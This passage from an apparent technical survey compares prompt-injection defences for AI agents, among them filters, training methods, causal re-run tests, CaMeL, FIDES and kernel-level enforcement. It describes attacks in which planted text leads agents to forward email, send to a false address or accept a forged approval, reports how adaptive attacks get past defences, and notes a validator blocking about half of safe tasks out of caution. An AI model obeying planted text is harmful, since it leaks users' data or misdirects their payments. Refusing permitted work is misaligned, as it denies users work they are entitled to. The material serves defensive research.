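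#### The cost of a forged approval

The forged approval in a document never led to an unsafe action, even with both checks off, because the Validator treated the claim as suspicious and refused. But it also refused about half of the safe tasks, so an outsider who could plant a document could stop much of the system's legitimate work.

The drop from 59.3% to 49.1% in the table comes from variation in the Validator's decisions, not from the checks, which can only block actions the Validator has already approved. The 95% confidence interval for the lower figure runs from 28% to 70%.

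To block fewer safe tasks, the researchers added a filter between the Researcher and the Validator. The filter is another call to the same model, with instructions to find claims that someone has already reviewed or approved the task. It removes those claims and leaves the rest of the summary. It removed the forged approval in 97.2% of attacked runs, and the share of safe tasks blocked fell from 49.1% to 7.4%. In a separate test on 60 clean documents, it removed nothing.

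With the filter, the Validator approved 3 of the 72 unsafe tasks (4.2%), compared with none before. Safin and colleagues suggest that the Validator had earlier rejected tasks out of general caution. Once the filter had removed the suspicious claim, the Validator assessed each task on its merits and made a few mistakes. The policy check blocked all three actions. Without that check, the filter would have made the system more useful but slightly less safe.

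The forged approval was also easy to spot because it contained an explicit statement of approval and a confidence score. A subtler claim, such as a remark that the office usually renews this licence, might get past both the filter and the Validator. The policy check would be unaffected, because it doesn't depend on the claim's wording. These results come from one model and 60 tasks, so the blocking rates in particular could be quite different with other models or tasks.

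Whether a policy check stops an attack depends on its rules. In the ServiceNow attack, a rule based on the administrator's permissions would have allowed every step, since the administrator could read one ticket and edit the other. A rule tied to the task would have stopped the attack, because categorising a ticket doesn't require copying text from another one. The office could similarly limit its purchasing agent to a list of approved suppliers, so that the agent would refuse to pay the maker if the maker wasn't on the list. If the maker was on the list, the false claim about the rival's data leak could still decide which program the office bought, and the purchase would have a valid signature and comply with the rules.

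## How well model training and filters catch injected text

Developers can also try to stop planted text before an agent acts on it. They can train the model to rank instructions by source, mark outside text in the prompt, filter each tool output, or re-run a step to test whether outside text caused the agent's next call. All four make an agent less likely to obey planted text, but none limits what the agent can do if it obeys anyway.

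### What AgentDojo measures

Most studies of these methods use AgentDojo, a benchmark from 2024. It simulates banking, travel, office work and the chat service Slack, and has 97 ordinary user tasks, such as scheduling a meeting. In attack runs, a tool output also contains planted text with a goal of its own. A program then checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's goal. This gives three scores:

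- **Benign utility** is the share of user tasks the agent completes when there is no attack.
- **Utility under attack** is the share it completes when planted text is present.
- **Attack success rate** is the share of attack runs in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

A low attack success rate means little without the utility score, which is the share of normal tasks the agent completes. *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter that chooses the permitted tools before the agent starts. With the model Qwen3-Max, no attack succeeded, but the filter lowered the utility score from 86% to 6%.

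AgentDojo's standard attacks are fixed texts, and newer models may have learned to recognise them in training. Yu and colleagues add that the benchmark mainly tests whether planted text triggers an unauthorised tool call. It is therefore a weaker test of attacks that change a value in a call the user wanted.

### Training models to rank instructions by source

Training can teach a model to prioritize the user's instructions over anything in a tool output. The training examples include commands planted in outside text, which the model learns to treat as data. The StruQ method puts outside text behind a special separator and trains the model on that format. SecAlign trains the model on pairs of answers, one that follows the user and one that obeys the planted command, so that it learns to prefer the first.

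He and colleagues tested StruQ and SecAlign on Llama 3 8B, a small model. Without either method, two kinds of fixed attack succeeded in 11% and 17% of runs. Both methods cut these rates to zero, but benign utility fell from 35% to 18% with StruQ and to 24% with SecAlign.

A later method, Meta-SecAlign, did better on the larger Llama 3.3 70B, reducing the success rate of the same attacks from about 20% to 0.8%. Benign utility rose from 60% to 78%. Much of the utility gain came from correcting small syntax errors that the original model often made in its tool calls, which had little to do with security.

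Training doesn't give the model a reliable way to check where text came from. Ye and colleagues' experiments with role tags suggest that models rely partly on the text's style to identify its source, so an attacker who finds a new style may undo some of the benefit of training.

### Marking outside text

Marking tool outputs takes less work than training the model because it changes only the prompt. The program can put delimiters around each output and tell the model that the text inside them is data. It can also repeat the user's request after the output, or alter the output throughout so that it looks different from the rest of the prompt, a technique called spotlighting.

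The evidence on delimiters is mixed. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, delimiters made almost no difference to GPT-4o, whose average attack success rate was 27% with them and 26% without. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect in agents that use the command line. Delimiters that named the type of source cut the average rate for five models from 58.2% to about 26%, and explicit instructions to ignore planted commands cut it to 14.3%.

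Nguyen and colleagues ran this comparison on tasks where undefended agents had done worst. Across their whole benchmark, attacks on undefended agents succeeded only 19.6% of the time, so the large reductions may not carry over to ordinary tasks. The effect on task completion also varied widely. The anti-injection instructions raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's completion rate under attack by 42 percentage points but lowered Gemma 3 12B's by 17.

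### Screening and parsing each tool output

A filter can inspect each tool output before the agent reads it. The simplest kind is a small classifier trained to recognise injections. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, one widely used classifier interfered with 61–65% of harmless tasks, while 10–18% of attacks still succeeded. General safety classifiers also did poorly on INFUSE, where Llama Guard and Qwen Guard, built mainly to screen chats, each left the attack success rate at about 44%.

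PromptArmor uses a general language model to find and remove planted instructions. In He and colleagues' tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash, it cut the average success rate of fixed attacks from 16.9% to 0.5%, while benign utility fell only from 58% to 54%. But it missed more than half of the plausible-looking memory attacks described earlier.

#### Tool-result parsing

In January 2026, Yu and colleagues proposed keeping only the data the agent needs, rather than looking for attacks. Before a tool call, the model states what data it expects, in what format and within what limits. After the tool responds, another call to the model extracts the matching data and discards the rest. If the office manager's agent needs Ana's email address, a contact record's comments field never enters its context.

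This works less well when the agent needs a long text, such as a review page, so Yu and colleagues added a second step. The program gives the tool output to the model and checks whether it tries to call a tool. If so, the program has the model delete the words that triggered the call.

These are the results with both steps against AgentDojo's strongest standard attack in the study:

| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, both steps | Benign utility, no defence | Benign utility, both steps |
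|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 26.5% | 0.5% | 61.9% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.2% | 0.0% | 49.5% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 29.8% | 0.1% | 83.5% | 45.4% |

Almost no attacks succeeded, but Qwen3-32B also lost nearly half of its normal tasks. The second step seems to have caused most of that loss, because the model often mistook useful data for a trigger and deleted it. When Qwen3-32B only parsed the outputs, with the whole conversation as context, it completed 72% of normal tasks and let through fewer than 1% of attacks on average.

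The method adds several model calls around each tool call, but the main results don't include the extra time or tokens. Yu and colleagues tested only fixed attacks, so the near-zero rates don't show how the parser would handle text written to mislead it.

### Re-running a step to find the cause of a tool call

Filters scan for suspicious wording, while a causal test checks whether the agent would still propose the same call if the outside text had less power to direct it.

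#### AttriGuard

He and colleagues published AttriGuard in March 2026. They start from an ideal measure of how much the outside text contributes to a proposed tool call $c$:

$$\text{CE}_t(c) = \log p_t(c) - \log p_t^{(0)}(c)$$

Here $p_t(c)$ is the probability that the model proposes call $c$ at step $t$ with the real tool outputs, and $p_t^{(0)}(c)$ is the probability when those outputs still supply facts but no longer steer the model. If the probability falls from 90% to 1%, the difference in natural logarithms is about 4.5, which suggests that the outside text caused the call. If it falls only to 85%, the difference is about 0.06, and the user's request probably explains the call.

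Commercial models don't usually reveal these probabilities, so AttriGuard approximates the test:

1. The agent proposes a tool call as usual.
2. Another language model rewrites the tool outputs to weaken any commands. For example, an order to copy in the vendor becomes a remark that the text asks for this.
3. The agent's model receives the same history with the rewritten outputs and proposes its next step again.
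4. If an equivalent call appears, the program executes the original one. Otherwise, it blocks the call and tells the agent to continue with the user's task.

The agent still uses the original outputs because rewriting can damage details it needs. In one test, using only the rewritten outputs lowered benign utility from 71% to 62%.

With AttriGuard, none of the fixed attacks in the main comparison succeeded on Gemini 2.5 Flash or Llama 3.3 70B. Benign utility rose from 58% to 67% on Gemini and fell from 60% to 54% on Llama. Tasks took nearly three times as long with either model. Llama lost more utility on long chains, with a drop of roughly 20% on travel tasks that could need up to 18 tool calls. Small differences between the two runs sometimes made AttriGuard block harmless calls.

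#### AgentSentry

AgentSentry, which first appeared in February 2026, runs its test whenever a tool output arrives. It replaces the user's request with a probe that tells the model to check the outside text for passages meant to direct the agent and to quote any it finds. Ordinary code then removes the quoted passages. The program compares what the agent proposes when given the original output with what it proposes when given the cleaned one, keeping the user's request the same in both cases.

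In one test, a user asked the agent to arrange a lunch, and a calendar entry contained instructions to read the user's unread email and forward it to the attacker. The agent first looked up a contact and created the event. It proposed both actions with and without the planted text, so AgentSentry allowed them. The agent then proposed reading the unread email. It did not propose this when the program removed the planted text, so AgentSentry withheld the action and let the agent continue from the cleaned output. The agent finished arranging the lunch without reading or forwarding the email.

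On AgentDojo's office tasks under attack, an agent using Qwen3-Max completed 92% of the user's tasks when it continued from the cleaned output, compared with 55% when AgentSentry stopped after an alarm.

No attack succeeded in 949 runs each on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Qwen3-Max, though the true success rate for each model could still be as high as 0.39% (95% confidence interval). Benign utility was 75–80% with the defence and 72–86% without it. On Qwen3-Max, the defence doubled the average time for attacked tasks and slightly more than doubled it for normal ones.

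Zhang and colleagues also tested AttriGuard and found average attack success rates of 1.5–7.3%, whereas the original paper by He and colleagues reported zero. The two studies used different models, and He and colleagues excluded 62 of 944 cases that they considered outside their method's scope. Even so, the new results show that a perfect score may not carry over to another set-up.

AgentSentry's own score didn't carry over to longer chains. Zhang and colleagues built 96 attacks that used delayed triggers, saved notes or separate fragments to spread their effect over 3 to 24 pieces of content. Eleven succeeded against AgentSentry and 71 against AttriGuard. AgentSentry was strongest on the shortest chains and weaker when planted text had to survive more steps before taking effect.

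### Attackers who revise their text

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argued for adaptive evaluation, in which the attacker knows about the defence and revises the text after each failure. These attacks got past defences that had looked strong in fixed tests.

He and colleagues adapted the paper's attack method to test AttriGuard and other defences. A program kept a varied collection of the most promising texts, a language model rewrote them, and a scorer rated how each new version performed against the agent. The attacker received a description of the defence and could see which calls it had blocked. The tests used 61 AgentDojo cases, with up to 200 attempts at each. A case counted as a success if any attempt worked:

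| Defence | Model | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MELON | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0% | 82.0% |
| PIGuard | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.9% | 52.5% |
| PromptArmor | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0% | 29.5% |
| AttriGuard | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0% | 6.6% |
| PromptArmor | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 41.0% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Llama 3.3 70B | 1.6% | 24.6% |
| AttriGuard | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 9.8% |

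PIGuard is a trained classifier. MELON, an earlier causal test, re-runs the agent with the user's request hidden and raises an alarm if the agent still proposes the same call. Its result shows that causal tests don't automatically withstand adaptive attacks.

AttriGuard held up much better, and the attack success rate on Gemini stayed at 6.6% when the attacker had 500 attempts. But its own designers ran the test, with a stronger rewriting setting than in their main experiments, and another group might find better attacks.

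Zhang and colleagues tried a smaller set of 36 altered attacks aimed at AgentSentry's weaknesses. Without a defence, 19 worked, and two of those also worked against AgentSentry. Their test didn't include a search of up to 200 attempts per case, so the result isn't comparable with AttriGuard's.

In November 2026, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *METAPI*, extended adaptive testing beyond AgentDojo. Their software turns existing benchmarks of agent ability into injection tests, and here it produced 183 attacks. An attacking model had up to 12 rounds to improve each text. The victim agent used DeepSeek V4 Flash. Each cell below gives the attack success rate, then benign utility:

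| Defence | Personal assistant | Customer service | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% / 82.5% | 45.9% / 96.0% | 44.4% / 82.2% |
| Spotlighting | 25.0% / 80.4% | 20.0% / 92.6% | 37.8% / 77.8% |
| Repeating the request | 20.8% / 73.6% | 24.7% / 88.8% | 22.2% / 68.9% |
| PromptArmor | 35.4% / 78.0% | 43.5% / 90.5% | 35.6% / 82.2% |
| MELON | 35.4% / 65.1% | 25.9% / 88.5% | 26.7% / 66.7% |

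None of the eight defences in the study combined strong security with high utility. Spotlighting kept most of the agent's utility but let through at least a fifth of the attacks. The study didn't include AttriGuard or AgentSentry, so it doesn't show whether the newer causal tests would do better in these environments.

### What developers report about their own models

Results from AI companies show progress, but they depend heavily on the test. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports figures from an August 2026 update. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks by GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker. In OpenAI's tests of indirect injection, the average attack success rates for the three GPT-5.6 models ranged from 2.9% to 3.8%. These figures are shares of attempts across OpenAI's test environments, not the chance that an attacker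 will break into a real product.

Attack success rates can vary considerably with the attacker. In an earlier test on GPT-5.1, OpenAI found that its automated attacker, GPT-Red, succeeded in 84% of indirect-injection scenarios and human testers in 13%. A low success rate for human attackers may therefore be a poor predictor of the rate for automated ones.

VentureBeat's *Anthropic's browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that added safeguards cut the attack success rate against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.5% per attempt, with the model's extended reasoning on. Training and filters together can evidently do much better than the model alone.

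Assessments of Anthropic's next generation of models conflict. In its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic says that Mythos 5 achieved the best result yet on an injection benchmark by Gray Swan, an outside security company. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* concludes from the same document that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections. The two assessments may rely on different tests, since Mythos 5 also falls between two earlier models on coding and computer-use safety in the card.

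None of these percentages are for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, the newest models from the three leading companies, so they shouldn't be read as current rates.

The number of attempts also matters. In tests of the older Claude Opus 4.6 that VentureBeat describes, a single attack on an agent using a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts.

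### A 2% miss rate over 20 outputs

Even a filter with a low miss rate can let something through in a long chain. Suppose an agent reads 20 tool outputs, each containing planted text, and its filter misses 2% of such texts. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

$$1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 0.33$$

or about one job in three. This is the chance that the agent reads some planted text, and it may still not obey. If only one of the 20 outputs contains planted text, the chance is 2%.

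The same calculation applies to false alarms. A filter that wrongly flags 2% of harmless outputs would interrupt about a third of normal jobs with 20 outputs.

However, the filter's errors are probably not independent. If the same planted text appears in all 20 outputs, the filter will probably classify it the same way each time. In the extreme case, there is a 2% chance that all 20 copies get through, and otherwise none do. The Opus 4.6 results suggest a similar pattern in models. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the cumulative success rate would have passed 90% after 12 attempts. It was still below 80% after 200, so some cases were much harder to attack than others.

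An attacker can also make the true miss rate far higher than 2%. That figure is an average over the texts the developer tested, but an attacker can search for a text that the filter misses and use it everywhere. Once the filter misses a text, the agent may restate it in a form that later checks don't recognise.

### False claims that read like ordinary data

All these methods are weak against text that contains no instruction. Yu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to send a payment to a doctor. The agent looks up the doctor's email address and finds a false one planted by an attacker. Tool-result parsing passes the false address on because it has the right format and the user asked for the payment.

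A causal test has trouble with such cases too. The agent is supposed to use the contact record, so its next call depends on outside text whether or not the address is correct. Both altered attacks that beat AgentSentry presented a false recipient as an ordinary fact. AgentSentry removes passages meant to direct the agent, but it doesn't check whether a plausible value is true. The false claim about a rival program's data leak can get through for the same reason, as it could with the action auditor described earlier.

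Wang and colleagues suggest looking at what the author of a text has a right to decide. A supplier may set the amount on its own bill, even if the amount is wrong, but a stranger's email may not change it. Job applicants may describe their qualifications but can't declare that the personnel department has approved them. Applying this rule requires knowing who wrote each piece of text, and the wording alone doesn't reliably show this.

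## Labelling data by origin and limiting what it can influence

The program around an agent can usually identify where each piece of text came from. It can label the data with its origin when it arrives, update the labels as the agent works, and check them before each consequential action. The check's result depends on the labels, however persuasive the planted text is.

### Labels and the rule for combining them

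*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses two kinds of label. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label lists who may read it. The user's request is normally trusted, while a public web page is untrusted but anyone may read it.

When a model or tool produces a result $z$ from inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the result takes the least trusted and most confidential label among them. If $T(x)$ means that $x$ is trusted and $R(x)$ is the set of people who may read it, the rule is

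$$T(z) = T(x_1) \land \dots \land T(x_n), \qquad R(z) = R(x_1) \cap \dots \cap R(x_n)$$

A single untrusted input makes the whole result untrusted. Limits on who may read the inputs also carry over to the result. If the office manager and Ana may read the payroll, and the office manager and a salesperson may read the customer list, only the office manager may read a report based on both.

The program can't determine which inputs shaped which words of the model's output, so it must treat every word as influenced by everything in the model's context. A summary of an untrusted page, or a summary of that summary, must therefore stay untrusted. If the program relabelled a summary as trusted because the office's own agent wrote it, an outsider could turn a comment into trusted data by getting the agent to summarise it.

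Before a consequential action, the program compares the labels with a policy. A policy for sending email might be:

$$\text{send} \iff T(\text{decision}) \land T(\text{recipient}) \land \text{recipient} \in R(\text{body})$$

The decision to send an email and the recipient's address must come from trusted data, and the recipient must be allowed to read the body. The body can contain untrusted data, because otherwise the agent could never email anyone a summary of a web page.

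### The invoicing job with labels

Suppose the office manager types Ana's address into the request, and the agent emails her a summary of the review page. In a second run, the office manager also asks the agent to copy in the vendor. The agent has to take the vendor's contact address from the page, where the attacker's comment gives a false one.

| Part of the email | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
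| Decision to send | From the user: trusted | From the user: trusted |
| Recipients | Ana, from the user: trusted | Ana and an address from the page: untrusted |
| Body | Summary of the page: untrusted, open to everyone | The same |
| Outcome | The program sends the email | The program blocks the email or asks the user |

The program would treat a genuine address from the page the same way, because the label records only where the address came from. In the first run, Ana may still receive the false claim about the rival program's data leak, because the policy allows an untrusted body.

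The table also assumes that the decision to send is trusted. An ordinary agent's decision isn't trusted once the agent has read the page, so the program would have to block even the first email. When Costa and colleagues added such checks to an ordinary agent running on GPT-4o, the share of AgentDojo's banking tasks it completed fell from 98.8% to 37.5%. A more useful design has to keep outside text away from the model that makes the decisions.

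### The two-model pattern

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting an assistant into two models. The privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools but never receives outside text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes data between the two models and stores it in named variables.

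To summarise an email, the privileged model asks the controller to fetch it and store it as `$VAR1`. It then requests a summary of `$VAR1` from the quarantined model, and the controller stores the result as `$VAR2`. Finally, it asks the controller to show `$VAR2` to the user. The privileged model sees only the variable names, except when the answer is one the controller can verify, such as a choice from a fixed list of categories. ChatGPT's isolated browsing model had no such restriction.

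If the controller works correctly, planted text can't make the assistant call a tool that the privileged model didn't choose. Willison gave no measurements. He called the solution "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use. *The Framing Gap* (2026) tested a similar split with Llama 3.1 8B. None of 210 attacks succeeded, and nine of ten summaries of harmless pages named the page's key subjects. The test conditions favoured the split, because the task had a single step and the plan didn't depend on the page.

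*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) illustrates a gap in the pattern with an example from Google DeepMind. A user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in meeting notes. The quarantined model extracts the address, but text planted in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model then sends the document to the attacker without reading the planted text.

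### CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published CaMeL in 2025 to close this gap. The privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a complete program in a restricted form of Python. For the second invoicing run, the program might look like this:

```
page    = open_page("invoicing review")
summary = ask_reader("Summarise the comparison", page)
address = ask_reader("Find the vendor's contact address", page)
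send_email(to=["ana@office.example", address], body=summary)
```

A custom interpreter runs the program. The quarantined model supplies the summary and the address, and the interpreter labels both as coming from the page. At the last line, the interpreter checks the call against the email tool's policy, finds that the recipient is untrusted, and either refuses the call or asks the user.

Since the plan exists before the agent reads anything, planted text can't add a step to it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) examines how much protection this provides by itself. AgentDojo's banking tests have 144 combinations of a user task and an attack. In 97 of them, the attack needs a tool call or file that the user's task would never involve, so a fixed plan generally stops it, and the labels matter mainly for the other 47.

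Garby and colleagues also ran CaMeL with and without its policy checks, repeating each of the 16 banking tasks three times. With the checks on, CaMeL resisted the attack in all 588 runs that finished. But the number of harmless runs completed, out of 48, fell from 32 to 18 with GPT-5.2 and from 34 to 18 with MiMo-v2.5. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) found a similar trade-off on newly generated cases. CaMeL cut the attack success rate from 17.5% to 2.5% but completed only 27.5% of tasks. The filter PromptArmor let through 7.5% of attacks and completed 90% of tasks.

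The planner also has to write code for handling a tool's output before seeing any of that output. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to teams of agents, needed full descriptions of every tool's output format to get reasonable results. It treats these descriptions as documentation that developers write only once.

### FIDES

FIDES, a Microsoft system by Costa and colleagues, lets the planner choose its actions one step at a time. After each tool call, FIDES shows the planner the output fields that won't make its context untrusted and replaces the rest with variable names. The planner can pass these variables to other tools or have a quarantined model process them. It can also read a variable's contents, but its context then becomes untrusted and FIDES blocks most later consequential actions.

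If the labels and policies are right, planted text can't trigger a consequential action that the policies reserve for trusted decisions. Costa and colleagues also proved that label tracking can prevent secret data from flowing directly to places an outsider can see. The proof doesn't cover what an outsider might infer from the order of the tool calls.

On GPT-4o, these shares of AgentDojo's user tasks succeeded when there was no attack:

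| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, checks | FIDES, checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES restored some of the task completion lost to the checks, except in travel. The policy let many travel tools run in an untrusted context, so the ordinary agent completed as many travel tasks with the checks as without them. FIDES did worse there because GPT-4o often used the variables badly. With the reasoning model o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

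Without the checks, 152 attacks genuinely succeeded against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks, none succeeded against either. However, the researchers had labelled a field as untrusted if any of AgentDojo's attacks used it. These results therefore show that enforcement works when the labels cover every place an attacker can write, but not that a company would manage to label its own data that well.

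#### Restricted output formats

Suppose a user asks an agent to check three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. The planner needs only a yes or no to decide whether to create the event. In FIDES, the planner can query the quarantined model for an answer in a fixed format, which the software enforces. The planner reads the answer and, if it is yes, has the quarantined model extract the date and guests into a variable. The planner then passes that variable to the calendar tool without reading its contents.

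FIDES includes the data's format in its label. A policy can then allow an action to depend on an untrusted yes or no, but not on untrusted free text. An attacker can still cause the wrong answer, as with L3M's three-word answers, and can also supply a false date.

The limit applies to each answer, so a policy also has to account for how many answers the planner requests. If each answer is one of $n$ options, $k$ answers carry up to $k \log_2 n$ bits. Ten answers that are each a letter of the alphabet can carry about 47 bits, enough to spell a short web address. FIDES's published results don't cover this feature, because most AgentDojo tasks didn't need it.

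### AgentSys

AgentSys (Wen et al., February 2026) is designed to keep an agent flexible. The main agent hands each tool call to a worker that has its own context and can start other workers. Raw tool outputs and the workers' reasoning never enter the main agent's context. Workers can return only values in an agreed format, and ordinary code checks the format.

This isolation alone reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.19%. Adding a sanitiser and a validator that reviews workers' requests for further tool calls lowered it to 0.78%. On another benchmark, ASB, the rate was 4.25%. The agent completed 64.4% of AgentDojo's harmless tasks, slightly more than an undefended agent's 63.5%, perhaps because a shorter context is easier to work with.

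Those figures look better than the ones for CaMeL and FIDES, but AgentSys makes attacks rare, whereas a policy based on correct labels rules some of them out. AgentSys checks only a value's format at the boundary, so a false address can pass, as it can with tool-result parsing. Some attacks also get through the isolation, as the 2.19% shows.

### False values in permitted fields

Labels limit where untrusted data can go, but they don't make it accurate. In FIDES, instructions in an email could make the quarantined model return an empty summary, which the planner would then send. Costa and colleagues point out that a stricter policy could require every argument to be trusted, but this would prevent the agent from sending summaries of outside text.

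Garby and colleagues found the same limit with Randori, their own agent. Only 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded, both in a task where the user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. CaMeL's designers reported a successful attack of the same kind and consider it outside CaMeL's scope. That is reasonable because the user delegated the decision to the file, but the exclusion covers a lot of ordinary work, since many office jobs involve paying invoices as written.

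### Mistakes in tracking labels

The guarantee also depends on the software tracking labels correctly. Garby and colleagues found several ways for CaMeL's interpreter to lose a label. In one, a program changes a variable only if an account balance is low. When the balance is high, the program skips that line and the interpreter doesn't mark the variable as secret, even though its unchanged value reveals that the balance is high. In another, inserting an untrusted value into a longer piece of text makes the interpreter treat the value as trusted.

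A third problem was outside the interpreter, in how CaMeL retries failed programs. Whether a policy blocked the previous attempt can reveal one bit of secret information. One bit hardly matters, but nothing limits how many times the leak can recur.

Garby and colleagues therefore wrote a small programming language for agents, with machine-checked proofs that its interpreter tracks labels correctly. Randori, which they built in this language, tests its plan in a simulated environment before running it on real data. With GPT-5.2 and enforcement always on, it completed 36 of 48 harmless banking runs, twice as many as CaMeL with its checks on. The comparison somewhat favours Randori because Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's policies and can make exceptions to them.

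### Plans that depend on what the agent reads

A user may ask an agent to do whatever is on a to-do list. The planner has to read the list before it can choose the steps, and this makes the context untrusted. By Costa and colleagues' count, the right steps depend on tool outputs in 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks, 10% of its travel tasks and about 43% of its banking and Slack tasks.

If the developer can foresee the possibilities, the planner can write a branch for each one in advance. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) does this for agents that operate a graphical interface. The privileged model writes the whole plan, including branches and loops, and a quarantined model then looks at the screen to determine which branch applies.

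Other cases need an exception to the rules, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes two established kinds. Endorsement treats selected untrusted data as trusted for a particular purpose, and declassification permits a particular release of secret data. Randori's planner can write endorsements into its program, but only before it has read any outside content. When Garby and colleagues removed this ability, Randori completed 30 of 48 harmless runs with one model, down from 36, and 26 with another, down from 31.

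Endorsement also enabled the two successful attacks on Randori, since the payment could go through only if the agent trusted the file. Proponents reply that an explicit exception is easier to review than a hidden gap in the tracking. That helps a developer decide which exceptions to allow, but an endorsed file can still contain false information.

### Labels that spread

Labels can become more restrictive as an agent works, but they can't become less restrictive without an exception. In a long job, this may lead to label creep, where nearly everything ends up labelled untrusted or secret and the program blocks harmless actions along with dangerous ones.

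*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated how a restrictive label spreads through teams of agents, without using a language model. Certain tool calls introduced the label, and every agent that received or passed on the resulting data acquired it. The researchers used the share of tool calls that carried the label as a rough measure of how much work a policy might block.

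Teams whose agents communicated directly had the least label creep. Routing everything through a central agent was worse, because that agent picked up every label and passed them all on. With 4 sensitive calls in a task of 20, central routing raised the share of labelled calls by about 5 percentage points over direct communication. Adding agents also reduced label creep, as did giving all the sensitive tools to the same few agents. But connecting every pair of agents directly creates 10 links to monitor for 5 agents and 190 for 20. Even the best arrangement left many calls labelled, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that agents also need safe ways to remove labels.

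One possible remedy is to pass on a label only if the data influenced the result. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) compares such a system, NeuroTaint, with FIDES. In 140 scenarios where outside data was present but did not influence the action, FIDES raised 94 false alarms and NeuroTaint raised 1. In another 40 scenarios, where outside data steered a decision indirectly, FIDES missed 23 and NeuroTaint missed 3. But NeuroTaint raised false alarms in all 14 scenarios designed around several sources or overlapping topics, so it can treat similarity as influence.

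*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) keeps the cautious rule but adds a second check when private records might reach an unknown recipient. A content checker compares the outgoing text with every record that could have contributed to it and decides whether the text reveals any of them, even in paraphrase. This could let through many harmless messages that the rule alone would block, but their security then depends on the checker's judgement.

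### Approval by habit

When a check fails, most of these systems can ask the user for approval. Willison expected this to work badly because users would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible. The CaMeL paper also acknowledges this problem and adds that users would have to write and maintain the policies.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, reply that labels can reduce how often an agent asks the user for approval. They argue that earlier comparisons unfairly measured a secure agent working without any approvals against an undefended one that could do anything. In practice, many products ask users before every consequential action. GitHub's Copilot Chat, for example, can run read-only tools by itself but needs approval for others.

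The researchers counted the approvals that agents would need on the AgentDojo tasks they completed. With o3-mini, an agent that asked before every consequential action needed 48.2 approvals on average. An agent that asked only when a label check failed needed 32.4 and had the same completion rate, while FIDES needed 18.8.

Their own agent, Prudentia, adds knowledge of the policies to FIDES so that it can look for a plan that won't trigger a check. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% versus 75.7%). With o3-mini, it completed 59.1% of tasks without any approvals, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for the agent that asked every time.

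Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data instead of approving each action based on it. If an email lists ten tasks, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. This saves a lot of effort, but a careless click then authorises all ten actions, and the user has to judge a whole email rather than a specific action, such as a payment.

No attack on AgentDojo succeeded in these tests, partly because the researchers assumed, without testing real users, that a person would spot and reject any harmful request. They suggest showing the label and the origin of the data in each request, so the office manager would at least know that an address came from a public comment. People may also answer more carefully if they are asked fewer questions, but that remains to be measured.

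### Enforcement in the operating system

CaMeL and FIDES require developers to rebuild the agent. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues, November 2026) presents Argus, which works with existing agents. Argus is a different system from the auditor ARGUS described earlier. It runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which every program must go through to open a file or connect to a server.

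Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a failing test, and text planted in a file tells the agent to upload a password for a cloud service. Argus handles this in four steps:

1. It records the user's request as it arrives from the keyboard or command line, and works out which files and servers the request covers. Text that the agent reads later can't add to this list.
2. When a process reads the password file, Argus marks the process and everything that receives data from it.
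3. When a marked process tries to contact a server that the user didn't name, Argus pauses it. Fixed rules decide the clear cases, and a language model judges the rest.
4. If the connection doesn't fit the request, Argus stops only that process. The agent sees that the command failed and can continue with the test.

The researchers ran 126 attack scenarios with real shell commands, five times each, and counted a scenario as successful if the attack worked even once:

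| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, Argus | False alarms on harmless runs |
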